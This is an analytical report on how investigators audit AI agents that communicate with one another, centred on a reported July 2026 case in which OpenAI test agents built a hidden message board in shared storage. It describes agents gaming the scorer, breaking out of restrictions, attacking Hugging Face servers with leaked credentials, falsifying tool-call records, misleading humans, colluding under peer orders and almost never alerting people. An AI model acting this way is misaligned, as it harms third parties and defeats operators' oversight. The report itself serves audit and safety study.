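The researchers count Lux among their confirmed "world-state lies". That label seems too harsh for at least some of the agents, because the official record listed the proposal as carried out by the town. An agent that relied on this record was mistaken, and the error was in the part of the shared store that agents had most reason to trust. As with "confirmed" in the deleted-folder example, an auditor has to ask what the writer of "implemented" had done before writing it.

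Checks against the database also changed the picture of the Claude town. The platform logged every action, including spoken lines, memory entries and votes, for a total of 70,489. A Gemini model read them all and flagged possible deception, and the researchers compared the flags with the records of credits, votes and events. The Claude agents had committed no crimes, but they had the most confirmed deceptions, which the crime figures alone would not have revealed. In 18 flagged actions, agents mostly begged for credits by claiming to have none when the ledger showed they had some. That number exaggerates how often this happened, since one false claim sent to five agents counts five times.

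### Whether agents adopt the norms around them

Emergence AI concludes more broadly from the mixed town that Claude agents which were peaceful among themselves took up intimidation and theft when they lived with other models. The logs contain little evidence for this. One of the town's two Claude agents committed no violations. The other, Kade, committed three in 4,122 actions, all on the tenth day and against Flora, which had burned down Kade's home twice. Kade may have been retaliating rather than adopting a group norm.

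The Grok agents changed more, with violations falling from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. More peaceful neighbours may have restrained them, but agents in a calmer town also have less to retaliate against. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to expose agents to the same provocation in both towns.

The company has since run another experiment, in which agents developed shorthand and new vocabulary. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Panic as Advanced AI Systems Develop a Chilling 'Secret' Language* (2026) claims that people can no longer decode the agents' language, but the article opens with the weaker claim that some messages became difficult for human observers to interpret.

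### AI Village

In the AI Village, agents use real websites and software. The research project AI Digest started it with four agents that ran for two hours a day, and it has grown to 27 agents that run for eight hours a day. The agents run on different models and share a group chat, email and documents. They typically work on a goal, such as opening an online store or forecasting the progress of AI, for one to three weeks. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file.

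Kozobarich describes how a false belief can start when an agent finds a gap in its memory, invents a plausible explanation and carries on as if it were fact. Within a session, agents that notice a mismatch often catch such errors by checking their own action logs. Once an agent has summarised its memory several times, no mismatch is left to notice. An observer who kept the original logs could still compare them with the memory file.

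Kozobarich's account of the mechanism is convincing, but an observer's description cannot show how often it happens. The Lux case is better evidence that a whole group can act on a false record, because the researchers could check the record against a database.

Observers of the Village also found that writing something down did not make it shared knowledge. Agents wrote onboarding guides without pointing newcomers to them, and recorded lessons that others later had to rediscover. Even after agents could search the Village's history, they made little practical use of it. Auditors may therefore find a rule in a shared file that no agent follows. Read counts like TerraLingua's can at least show whether any agent opened the file.

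### Wiki posts by OpenAI agents

In 2026, outside investigators found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public wikis, most of them on a little-used German-language site called DSE wiki. The investigators published the posts at Collusion Wiki. The agents had to answer a series of questions, usually five, by researching the web, sometimes with only about a minute for each question after the first. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. Many received questions that other agents had already answered, so they used the wiki to exchange answers, ask what was coming next and share ways around their restrictions.

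The wiki's administrator had deleted many of the pages. The investigators used the site's edit history to rebuild them, but a few could not be recovered. The history keeps every edit of more than 64 characters, while another affected wiki kept only edits of more than 100. The investigators also used the history to trace how the agents adapted. One agent noticed that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ".

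To work out who had written the posts, the investigators combined several kinds of evidence:

- **Names:** Agents signed with names such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone could have chosen such a name, so this is weak evidence alone.
- **Addresses of the writers:** About 98.5% of roughly 17,000 edits on DSE wiki came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses, though many other companies do too.
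- **Addresses of the readers:** Within minutes of an edit, requests for the same page usually arrived from addresses that OpenAI lists for its page-fetching tool.
- **Scale:** More than 3,700 different names appeared over six weeks, which would have been expensive for an outsider to produce.
- **Visits by staff:** From June 21, people browsed the pages from addresses registered to OpenAI. The agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a few edits in early July.

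Together, these points are strong evidence that the agents ran on OpenAI models and good evidence that OpenAI ran them itself. The investigators infer from the timing of the last point that OpenAI probably intervened. They believe these agents were separate from the group in the July incident.

Attributing posts to individual agents is much harder. The 3,700 names are not a count of agents, because an agent could use several names or share one with others. The fetching tool's addresses indicate that OpenAI's software read a page, but not which agent requested it. Message tracing, which matches a message to the agents that wrote and read it, requires the operator's transcripts.

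Without the chains of thought, the investigators also could not determine the agents' motives or strategy. For example, one agent posted a method for getting around network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another claimed that it had worked. The wiki contains no proof that it did, and readers cannot tell whether the second agent understood that it was breaking a rule or saw the method as an ordinary technical fix. The investigators could not establish whether the task was part of training or a test.

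Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, warns that such communication could make it easier for agents to develop misaligned goals of their own. The posts support a narrower concern, since they show agents cooperating on an assigned task by means that the operator had tried to block.

### How much of Moltbook people wrote

Moltbook is a public forum, similar to Reddit, on which AI agents post, comment and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents and treats every participant as an agent. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), however, notes early reports that the site did little or nothing to verify whether accounts were run by people or agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who bypassed the site's verification to post spam and plant instructions aimed at agents.

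People also shape what genuine agents write. According to *When Agents Talk*, owners set their agents' beliefs and personality in a file called SOUL.md and their posting rules in other configuration files. An agent that preaches a doctrine on Moltbook may have picked it up from other agents, or its owner may have written it into SOUL.md. If many owners copied the same file, their agents would share a vocabulary without having read one another's posts.

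*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate the two influences by the timing of posts. Agents that run on an automatic schedule tend to post at regular intervals, and a person who steps in disturbs the pattern. The study measures irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an author's posts divided by their average. An author that posts every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of one, one and ten hours, which also average four, scores above 1. The study treats authors below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people.

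The study found 158 clusters of similar content across 226,938 posts. Several clusters contained only posts by human-influenced authors, whose posts were concentrated in promotion and spam. Posts by autonomous authors were spread more evenly over technical, philosophical and social subjects.

Timing is a useful clue to human involvement, but it can mislead in both directions. A person can write posts and have a program publish them on schedule, and an agent may post irregularly because it responds to events. The more important limit is that timing doesn't show who wrote the agent's configuration file. It can help estimate how often people intervened while the agent was running, but not how much of its outlook they had supplied beforehand, and no reliable figure exists for the total human share.

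How much the agents interacted is also in doubt. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that only about 1% of the links between agents were mutual, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the activity may be a thin imitation of human forums or a very different form of social life. Attention was also extremely uneven. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a tenth of the posts received almost 97% of upvotes. A few popular posts could still spread a convention to agents that never replied, but public data do not show which agents read them.

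*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) examined how accounts on Moltbook describe AI identity. The researchers did not verify that every account was non-human, although the most active one published 6,384 posts in 15 days, more than 400 a day, which suggests automation. They also had no comparable sample from a human forum. They consider this the study's most important gap, because people discussing AI news might have produced the same patterns.

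## The OpenAI message board of July 2026

Investigators of the OpenAI message board could usually tell who wrote a post and which agents read it, which outsiders who study Moltbook often cannot do. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examined the case together, and OpenAI gave them the messages and most of the transcripts, including chains of thought. These records show what the agents posted and many of the reasons they gave for adopting a convention or following an order.

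### From a request for help to an attack

From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified bug and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and kept each one in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment.

Many of them had little or no chance of success. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents that got stuck looked for another way to pass, and one of the few tools they had was Artifactory, a store of software packages that the sandboxes shared. Agents could create folders there and see the names of folders others had created, so they could use the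 names to send messages.

The agent that founded the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About seven hours after learning that it could create folders, it concluded that its task was impossible. At about 23:00 UTC on July 8, it asked for help in a folder name. (OpenAI dates the first message to 16:01, which may refer to one of the founder's earlier test folders.) Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The founder did not realise that it had started this, and reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. It was partly right, because other agents had started a smaller board in a different part of the store about five hours before.

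By July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. In the first hours, most agents were trying to solve their own tasks. By July 10, most messages were about joint projects to trick the program that would score the agents. The agents wrongly expected this program to check how they had obtained their flags.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of these projects. Agents hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. On July 10, an agent called 38148c found credentials online for Hugging Face accounts and posted them on the board. The next morning, it found a way to read files on the company's servers. METR followed the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours by then. The share taking part in the attack rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%, although some may have joined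 only briefly.

About 700 agents joined. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and METR could not establish why. The eleven agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators had all stopped by early that day. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

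### How to read a message

The founder's first message was:

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| zz | The prefix that marks an entry as a message |
| HELP | The type of message, here a request |
| PHASEONE | Short for the target program, PhaseOneDecompresserFuzzer |
| ARV010841 | The bug that the agent had to use |
| NO_CONSUMER | Nothing else in the program uses the output of the faulty code, so the bug cannot reveal the flag |
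| SEEK_IDEA | The agent wants suggestions |

In plain English: "Help! I am working on PhaseOne, bug ARV010841. Nothing uses the faulty code's output. Does anyone have an idea?"

None of the words is invented, but an outsider lacks the context. Other agents largely had it because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. METR found that agents often seemed to understand such messages at once. The investigators first thought PHASEONE was a phase in one of the joint projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

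The prefix probably began as a way to get noticed. The tool that agents used to read the store listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so names beginning with "zz" came first. The founder may have got the idea from "zzhacked", an entry it saw when it first looked at the store. The "ZZZ" on DSE wiki was instead meant to protect a page from deletion, so an auditor cannot tell what a prefix is for just by looking at it.

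Agents on the main board more likely copied "zz" from one another than chose it independently, because they normally saw the board's existing messages before they posted. Agents that run on the same model might all have chosen "zz" without copying, but the smaller board is evidence against this. The two messages that METR quotes from it do not begin with "zz", and they separate words with hyphens, while agents on the main board used underscores. However, two messages are a small sample, and the smaller board worked differently, so its users may have had no reason to care about sorting.

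Later messages had more parts:

| Part | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Type | ASK, OFFER, IDEA, URG, R | Marks a question, an offer, an idea, an urgent alert or a reply |
| Handle | LIBRAW42535 | Names the sender |
| Addressee | TO_FEBFE78B | Names the agent that should read the message |
| Time | OS2113 | Apparently gives the time of day in UTC |
| Reply address | REPLY_zzANSWER_V8REG | Tells others how to begin the name of their answer |

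Agents often took their handles from their tasks, so agents with the same task could have similar handles, such as 23619B and 23619E. METR traced messages to their writers and found that a handle usually belonged to a single agent, though on July 13 an agent admitted that it had posted under another's name by mistake. Some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically.

The four digits in the time label appear to give the time of writing. One agent posted a note containing "OS2113" at 21:13 UTC, and the digits in other messages are also valid clock times. METR refers to one sender as V8REG_OS1608, but that agent asked for answers to "zzANSWER_V8REG", so its handle was probably V8REG and 16:08 was the time it wrote. An auditor who counted each combination of handle and time as a separate agent would greatly overestimate the size of the group.

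Reply addresses let agents find their answers among thousands of other entries. When an agent called 9180 asked LIBRAW42535 for help, it requested an answer beginning "zzANSWER9180". All answers to 9180 with that beginning would appear together in an alphabetical list. LIBRAW42535 began its answer that way and ended it with its own reply address.

Agents never settled on a single word for each type of message. A request could begin with HELP, ASK or Q, and a reply with ANSWER, REPLY or R. METR sorted messages mainly by these opening words. Excluding files and entries it could not classify, about 53% shared information or ideas, 27% asked for something and 10% reported results. About 5% were coordination messages, such as assignments and HOLDs, and the rest were automatic logs. The true share of coordination may be higher, since an agent could give an order in a message that began with another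 word.

Agents needed a separate convention for files because a folder name can hold only a short text. They encoded each file as text, cut it into numbered pieces and posted each piece as a separate entry. About 5,900 files posted this way took up more than a million entries.

Some ordinary words also acquired special meanings. Agents called a peer "poisoned" if it had seen its flag through a shortcut, because they believed it could no longer pass. A "lane" was a line of work within a larger project, which several agents could join. METR inferred from context that "oracle" probably referred to the information an experiment would provide.

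The agents may have learned the general habit of messaging one another in training. OpenAI reports that agents had been leaving one another notes in Artifactory since May, and that during that period it trained the research model behind most of the July activity. It had also trained the model to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. As in the dispute over the naming game, training may explain why the agents were so ready to coordinate, but it would not explain the details they worked out on the board, such as personal mailboxes.

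### How mailboxes spread

At 21:13 UTC on July 9, an agent called AIC71C created the first personal mailbox that METR could identify, a folder named "zzMAILBOX_AIC71C_RESET" in which other agents could place messages as subfolders. AIC71C created it because so many messages had piled up at the top level of the board that the list of their names had reached 14 megabytes. It announced the mailbox in a note asking one other agent to post a result there if convenient, but no agent ever used it.

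About five hours later, 23619E ran into the same problem. It considered a folder where others could leave messages, noted that this was not the existing convention, and decided to introduce it as a new one. It created "zzINBOX23619E" and publicly told other agents how to use it. METR believes 23619E invented the mailbox independently, which fits its reasoning and its use of a different word. Without the chain of thought, an auditor who saw two mailboxes created five hours apart might well conclude that the second agent had copied the first.

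A few minutes later, 23619E tried to leave a message in an inbox for 23619B, which apparently had the same task. The inbox didn't exist, so 23619E posted at the top level as usual. It was already following its own convention before anyone else knew about it. About five hours later, 23619B left a message in 23619E's inbox. By July 11, 23619E's inbox held 12 messages, and 23619B had an inbox too.

The earliest clear case of copying came about eight hours after 23619E's invention, or 13 hours after the first mailbox. An agent created "zzINBOX_H3BLOSC". Seven minutes later, another agent inspected that inbox, decided to use the new convention because an inbox would be easier to read than the whole board, and created "zzINBOX_CURR25167X", which eventually received 124 entries.

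METR counted 19,504 mailbox messages through the end of July 13. The count may include messages from outside personal inboxes, because METR identified inboxes by patterns in folder names, and some of the patterns it tried also matched shared channels and threads.

A mailbox was useful in itself, unlike a name in the naming game. It solved a problem that grew as the board filled up, which may be why two agents invented it independently. But usefulness alone did not make it spread, since AIC71C's mailbox was as practical as 23619E's and only 23619E's spread. This may be because 23619E gave public instructions and a partner with the same task replied, though a single comparison is not enough to establish that.

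### Who assigned the work

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. It asked the founder for its notes. The founder reasoned that the new agent could take over the research and posted an encoded dossier of its findings and unfinished projects. After reading the dossier, the new agent decided it did not need to inspect some source code because the founder had already done so.

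The successor reasoned that it should delegate rather than own everything, and it sent hundreds of assignments. The agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had at some point received an assignment that came directly or indirectly from the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The figure also doesn't show how many of these agents did the work.

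The group had several coordinators whose influence rose and fell with their projects, and no agent was in charge of them all. METR estimates that the successor sent about 20% of all assignments on July 9, its first day, and only about 5% by July 11. It did not lead the attack on Hugging Face, where the main coordinators included JAN183411, which had been the first to run commands on the company's servers, and an agent called LILY. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* overstates the successor's control when it describes a "sprawling hierarchy" with the successor as its "new boss".

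Most agents joined the attack without being ordered to. METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive for each. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. METR did not have time to check these labels closely. At least some agents were also influenced by what others were doing. One acknowledged that the attack went beyond its task, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it."

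The successor had the most influence where agents had to risk their own success. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of any agent that ran them. The successor often assigned long-running agents to recruit volunteers for these, and the recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. Many agents stated their remaining budget in their messages, which would have made suitable candidates easy to find.

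An agent called KAM1196A promised to run such an experiment. It reasoned: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It then tried to put off the experiment for two hours, so the quotation alone makes it seem more obedient than it was. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result could "save hundreds". KAM1196A weighed its reluctance against the benefit to the group and decided to go ahead. METR did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

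Other agents put their own task first. An agent called 49903 had proposed that agents leave behind small programs to report on the scorer after their runs ended. Several agents tried this at some risk to themselves. But 49903 deleted its own program minutes before submitting its work, because it judged that the program was more likely to spoil its result than to teach the group anything new.

### HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP

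Agents often worked on the same files and tools, and used four words to avoid getting in one another's way:

| Word | Use on the board |
|---|---|
| owner | The agent responsible for a file or project, and sometimes the only one that was supposed to change it |
| HOLD | A request that others wait, or a statement that the sender itself is waiting |
| VETO | An objection that should block another agent's proposal |
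| STOP | A call to break off an action |

When an agent complained that others had ignored its HOLD, it meant an order it had given them, but when an agent wrote "I_HOLD", it was promising not to act. A reviewer who only counted uses of the word would confuse attempts to control others with offers to give way.

In one case, the conventions worked much as a human team might have wanted. A team had placed a file in the store, and only its owner, agent B, was supposed to change it. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It recalled that another agent, C, had once waited in a similar situation and then restored the file. D followed that precedent. It announced a countdown and uploaded its copy when no one vetoed the plan. B later returned, thanked D and left further changes to D.

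A veto also stopped an agent from contacting a person. The agent had found email credentials on a computer the group had broken into, and it considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Unsure whether this was appropriate, it asked the board for consent or a veto. An agent signing as 38148C vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). The first agent accepted this, writing "Clear VETO, do not email." The objector was apparently the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials, so it was setting a limit within the attack rather than opposing it.

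This veto worked because the agent asked first and waited for an answer. Another agent announced a riskier plan and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. Agents see messages only when they read the board, and they may be busy with long commands, so few could have read the plan in time. None replied, and the agent treated the silence as approval. An auditor reading only the board would find an announcement, no veto and then the action, just as in D's case. To tell the two apart, the auditor would have to check how long the agent had waited and who had read the announcement.

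Agents did not always obey a HOLD. One saw that many others were violating a HOLD but still respected it. Another discovered that someone had overwritten shared code despite its HOLD, so a planned job would run the wrong program. It wanted to restore the code and post a VETO before the job started.

Some agents also used these words to decide what they were allowed to do. One agent with access to a cloud service's credentials noted that there were no HOLDs and that the board did not prohibit using the credentials outside Hugging Face. It concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to. But the agents had developed HOLD to manage shared infrastructure, and no agent on the board had the right to authorise the use of someone else's credentials. The deletion agent in the storage example made a similar mistake when it treated another agent's list as permission.

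Very few agents thought of asking or alerting a human. METR searched all the transcripts and found three to six cases in which an agent considered reporting what was going on, and none in which it tried to. Some agents raised their concerns on the board instead.

### Whether the coordination helped

In the period METR studied, the group never achieved its main goal of finding a general way to get past the scorer. METR cautions that it is hard to know how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

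The best evidence that the board helped comes from experiments that no agent could have carried out alone. OpenAI's system shut down each agent when it submitted its work, so the agent could not see what the scorer did next. But an agent could leave a program running, and others could read what the program reported on the board. After many failed attempts, an agent called URI23816B volunteered to do this, and a dozen or more others seem to have offered it ideas, files or corrections. Its program revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, which was new information but a small result for so much work.

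The efforts to predict restarts look more like a distraction. The agents' sandboxes sometimes reset without warning, and agents hoped to use these resets to swap their target programs for easier ones. After a few resets, one agent announced that they came at regular intervals and told a team to prepare for the next wave of resets. Others soon showed that the agent was wrong. The successor then appointed an owner for the problem, who made little progress. Another agent later made a similar forecast and persuaded others to speed up their experiments, but the wave did not come at the predicted time.

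The successor also assigned agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's servers and the programs they had to attack. They found none, and METR could not determine why some agents had expected one. The search looked well organised because it had a clear assignment and a prompt report, but the reason for starting it was poor.

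## How investigators reconstructed the message board

The investigators had to match the board's entries with the agents' transcripts to find out who wrote a message and what it led to. The entries showed each message and when it appeared, but identified senders only by names they had chosen for themselves. The transcripts contained each agent's actions and reasoning, but not the times of individual actions. METR describes the matching in enough detail for another team with similar access to repeat most of it.

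### The records and the access

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had selected the data. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on what the company gave them.

On July 20, OpenAI copied the part of the store that held the main board, about 20 million files and folders. The investigators reconstructed the board from only the roughly 1.2 million whose names began with "zz". An OpenAI researcher helped them check the other 18.8 million, which did not look like deliberate communication. Most seemed to be left over from attempts to cheat, such as requests for web pages about hacking tests.

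The final analysis used about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or word fragments) long. Two million tokens of ordinary English, or about 1.5 million words, would take a person around 100 hours to read. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI "analysis agents", which read and summarised the records. These agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and made mistakes. OpenAI paid for the model use, which METR says cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript.

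Hugging Face had already reconstructed the attack from its own logs. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes running analysis agents over more than 17,000 logged events. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later account in which the company grouped about 17,600 actions into some 6,280 clusters. Working from these logs of actions, Hugging Face wrote of a single agent and inferred that its goal was to steal the test's solutions.

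The transcripts led to different conclusions on both points. There were many attackers, and of the 100 agents whose motives METR analysed, about 60 mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' runs. METR considers these two motives hard to separate, but investigators could hardly have inferred from action logs alone that the scorer was the main interest.

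### Rejoining files and sorting messages

Agents had posted files in pieces, so the investigators first had to put these back together. Suppose an agent wants to share a file that contains only the word "hello". In base64, a common way to write any file as plain characters, this becomes `aGVsbG8=`. The agent could post it as two entries:

`zzFILE_DEMO_1of2_aGVs`

`zzFILE_DEMO_2of2_bG8=`

A program can group the entries by their shared beginning, order them by number, join the last parts and decode the result. The real files were harder to reconstruct because agents numbered and labelled their pieces in many ways. The investigators used broad search patterns to find possible groups, then tried to decode each group and checked whether the result was a valid file of a known type.

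The investigators identified 5,855 files this way and decoded 4,489 of them, or 77%. The other 1,366 were clearly files but had missing or damaged pieces. The investigators left another 918 groups uncategorised because they looked like files but there wasn't enough evidence to be sure. They opened or ran only a small part of what they decoded, so most of the files remain unstudied.

Rejoining the files also lets the investigators count each file once, by giving each piece a weight of one divided by the number of pieces in its file. A chart of raw entries would mostly show who was uploading large archives, because file pieces made up 87% of all "zz" entries.

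They sorted the remaining messages with regular expressions, which are formulas that describe a pattern of characters. For example, a message that began with "zzHOLD" counted as coordination, and one that began with "zzASK" counted as a question. Anyone who runs the same rules on the same entries gets the same result, which is not true of a language model's judgment. But the rules depend only on a message's form. When the founder's successor told other agents to search for a link between Hugging Face's servers and their target programs, the rules classified this assignment as information-sharing because the message began with "zzR", for reply.

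The rule for identifying messages addressed to a particular agent was strict, to avoid false matches. It required an opening such as "ANSWER" or "REPLY" as well as the word "TO" or "FROM". When agent 9180 asked LIBRAW42535 for help, its message began `zzASK9180_TO_LIBRAW42535`. The rule missed this request because "ASK" was not one of the accepted openings, but it counted the answer. METR suspects that its total of 24,778 addressed messages is much too low.

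Other rules probably overcounted. One was meant to find reports from programs that agents had left running to observe the scorer, and it returned 351 matches. METR expects most of these to be false, because an agent that set off its own program by accident produced the same kind of text. Signed messages were the easiest to verify. An analysis agent tested possible signatures against 19 public keys that agents had posted and found 429 valid signatures.

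### Tracing messages to the agents that wrote them

The board did not verify senders' names, so the investigators traced each message by searching the transcripts for its writer and readers. To test how well this worked, they drew 100 messages at random from those posted between July 7 and July 13, excluding files. An analysis agent then searched every transcript for the tool call that wrote each message, with instructions to try other methods if its first search failed.

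It found the exact tool call for 93 messages. For six more, it found an agent that had written the message or the program behind it, but not the tool call itself. It could not find the writer of the last one. These figures follow METR's text because its itemised list has seven messages in the second group, which would bring the total to 101 instead of 100.

Some of the incomplete matches were messages that appeared after their writer's transcript had ended, one 30 minutes later and another two hours later. A third came about three and a half hours after the end, from a program that posted a message whenever a certain command ran. Its writer was probably still running too, which would mean the end of the transcript is missing.

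Two messages came from an agent whose sandbox had reset. A reset erased recent activity from the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but left its messages on the board. In its chain of thought, this agent puzzled over messages it had apparently written but did not remember sending.

### How much of the activity the transcripts covered

Tracing messages can also reveal missing transcripts. If no transcript can be found for the writer of a message on the board, either the search failed or a transcript is missing. This let the investigators check OpenAI's selection of transcripts without relying on the company's description of it. However, OpenAI supplied both the board records and the transcripts, so the method would not detect an agent that was absent from both.

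The check mattered because the first transcripts covered only a small part of the activity. OpenAI began with about 80 transcripts and added about 200 during the first visit, around 285 in total. It chose them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. On the second visit, the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those.

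Three out of 15 is 20%, but such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. The textbook 95% interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), would run from just below zero to 40%, and a share cannot be negative. The Wilson interval works better for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of messages and z is 1.96. With p = 0.2 and n = 15, the middle of the interval is 0.328/1.256 = 0.261, and the margin on each side is 0.240/1.256 = 0.191, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 45%. The table applies the same formula to the other samples.

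| Transcripts | Messages sampled | Traced | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 285, METR's search | 15 about the attack | 3 (20%) | 7% to 45% |
| About 285, OpenAI's closer search | The same 15 | 6 (40%) | 20% to 64% |
| About 285, OpenAI's larger sample | About 300 about the attack | About 25% | 20% to 30% |
| About 1,300, exact action found | 100 on any subject | 93 (93%) | 86% to 97% |
| About 1,300, at least the agent found | 100 on any subject | 99 (99%) | 94.6% to 99.8% |

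The intervals account only for chance in drawing the sample, not for failed searches. Failed searches mattered, since OpenAI found twice as many writers for the same 15 messages. OpenAI expected its own figure of 25% to be slightly too low for this reason too, and estimated the true coverage at roughly 30%.

The small sample was enough to show that much of the evidence was missing, because every interval for the first set was far below 90% coverage. The investigators had proposed a broader selection of data on August 3, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing transcripts to save time. When the investigators reported that those transcripts contained only a minority of the activity, OpenAI repeated the test and invited them back to study a more complete set.

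OpenAI chose the new set by a simpler rule, taking every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that contained the name of the main board's location followed by "zz". There were 1,196 of these, 1,074 from the research model that most of the agents ran on and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets together contained about 1,300 different transcripts, so roughly 100 of the original 285 must have failed the new rule. The earlier search for signs of intrusion had therefore included agents that weren't part of this group and missed most of those that were.

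The first set would have been particularly misleading about how ideas spread. If a claim passed through four messages, each by a different agent, and each agent had a 25% chance of being in the set, all four would be there only 0.4% of the time. At 99% coverage, the figure rises to 96%. These calculations assume the chances were independent, which they were not, since a search for intrusion terms tends to pick out agents that worked on the same thing. That bias also makes hacking look more common among the agents than it was.

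After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, and they did not know whether a name on the board consistently referred to one agent. With the larger set they could trace almost any message, which let them resolve the uncertainty about names and work out the order of events in the large projects.

METR concludes that the agents in its final set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the main board. That is a fair reading of the sample result of 99 in 100, though the interval reaches just below 95%. METR estimates that the transcripts contain less of the activity, a bit over 90%, because resets erased some of it and an unknown number of transcripts end too early. A separate calculation attributed a loss of 3% to 4% to resets, which is consistent with the two messages lost to resets in the sample of 100.

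### Rebuilding the times

The investigators also needed the order of events to tell who influenced whom. The store recorded when each entry appeared, but the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. OpenAI said it could not recover the timing of individual actions with the time and computing power available.

The investigators estimated when each step happened from moments when an agent learned the time, for instance by running a command that prints the date or receiving a dated reply from a web server. An analysis agent wrote a program to collect these clock readings and discard any that were out of order or fell outside the run. The method then assigned evenly spaced times to the steps between readings.

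For example, suppose an agent sees 14:00 at step 100 and 14:20 at step 140. The investigators would allow half a minute per step and place step 110 at 14:05. This estimate is good if the steps took about equally long. But if one command soon after step 100 took 15 of the 20 minutes, step 110 happened at about 14:16. Frequent clock readings keep such errors small. For steps before the first reading or after the last, the investigators extended the pattern of nearby readings if at least four fitted it well, and otherwise used the run's start or end time.

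To test the method, the investigators hid one clock reading at a time and estimated it from the others. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds. Nine in ten estimates were within about a minute and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of the estimates, because clock readings tend to come in clusters. A hidden reading usually has others close by, while many ordinary actions do not. OpenAI therefore looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The ten clock readings were correct to within seconds, and the estimates for ten actions between readings were correct to within a few minutes. This is reassuring, but even if a fifth of all estimates were badly off, ten random ones would all look right about 11% of the time. METR accepts that some estimates near the start or end of a run, or far from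 any reading, may be wrong by hours.

The times are precise enough to follow an idea that took hours to spread, but not always to determine which agent had it first. Three agents seem to have falsified the output of a tool call shortly before the agent whose method for doing so became popular, but METR could not rule out that this order was due to inaccurate times.

The method also depended on luck, because agents often received clock readings through internet access they were not supposed to have. A well-contained group might leave fewer of these readings. If the operator recorded the time of every tool call, investigators could skip this step.

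### Searching every transcript for a behaviour

On their first visit, the investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for each behaviour. They later ran twelve classifier sweeps, each using a model to search every transcript for passages that showed a specified behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol read each context window (the part of a run that the agent's model could see at one time) and listed the most relevant entries. For each entry, it described what was happening, assigned a subcategory where one applied, and rated the importance from 1 to 5.

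An analysis agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, looked at the surrounding text in the transcripts, and wrote a report on how common the behaviour was.

| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacking Hugging Face | Roughly 700 agents |
| Communicating outside the main board | Several other channels |
| Deleting or changing messages | Attempts, but no success |
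| Hacking others on the way to Hugging Face | No other major target besides OpenAI, on a quick reading |
| Taking part in large joint projects | Little time to read the results |
| Forming teams and coordinating | Little time to read the results |
| Helping peers without benefit to the agent's own task | Many examples |
| Deceiving humans | Some examples, such as harmless-sounding descriptions of malicious code |
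| Evading security checks | Many examples in an earlier sweep, little time to read the final one |
| Tampering with transcripts | Many attempts, with falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts |
| Manipulating the agent's own chain of thought | No evidence |
| Alerting humans | Three to six agents considered it, none tried |

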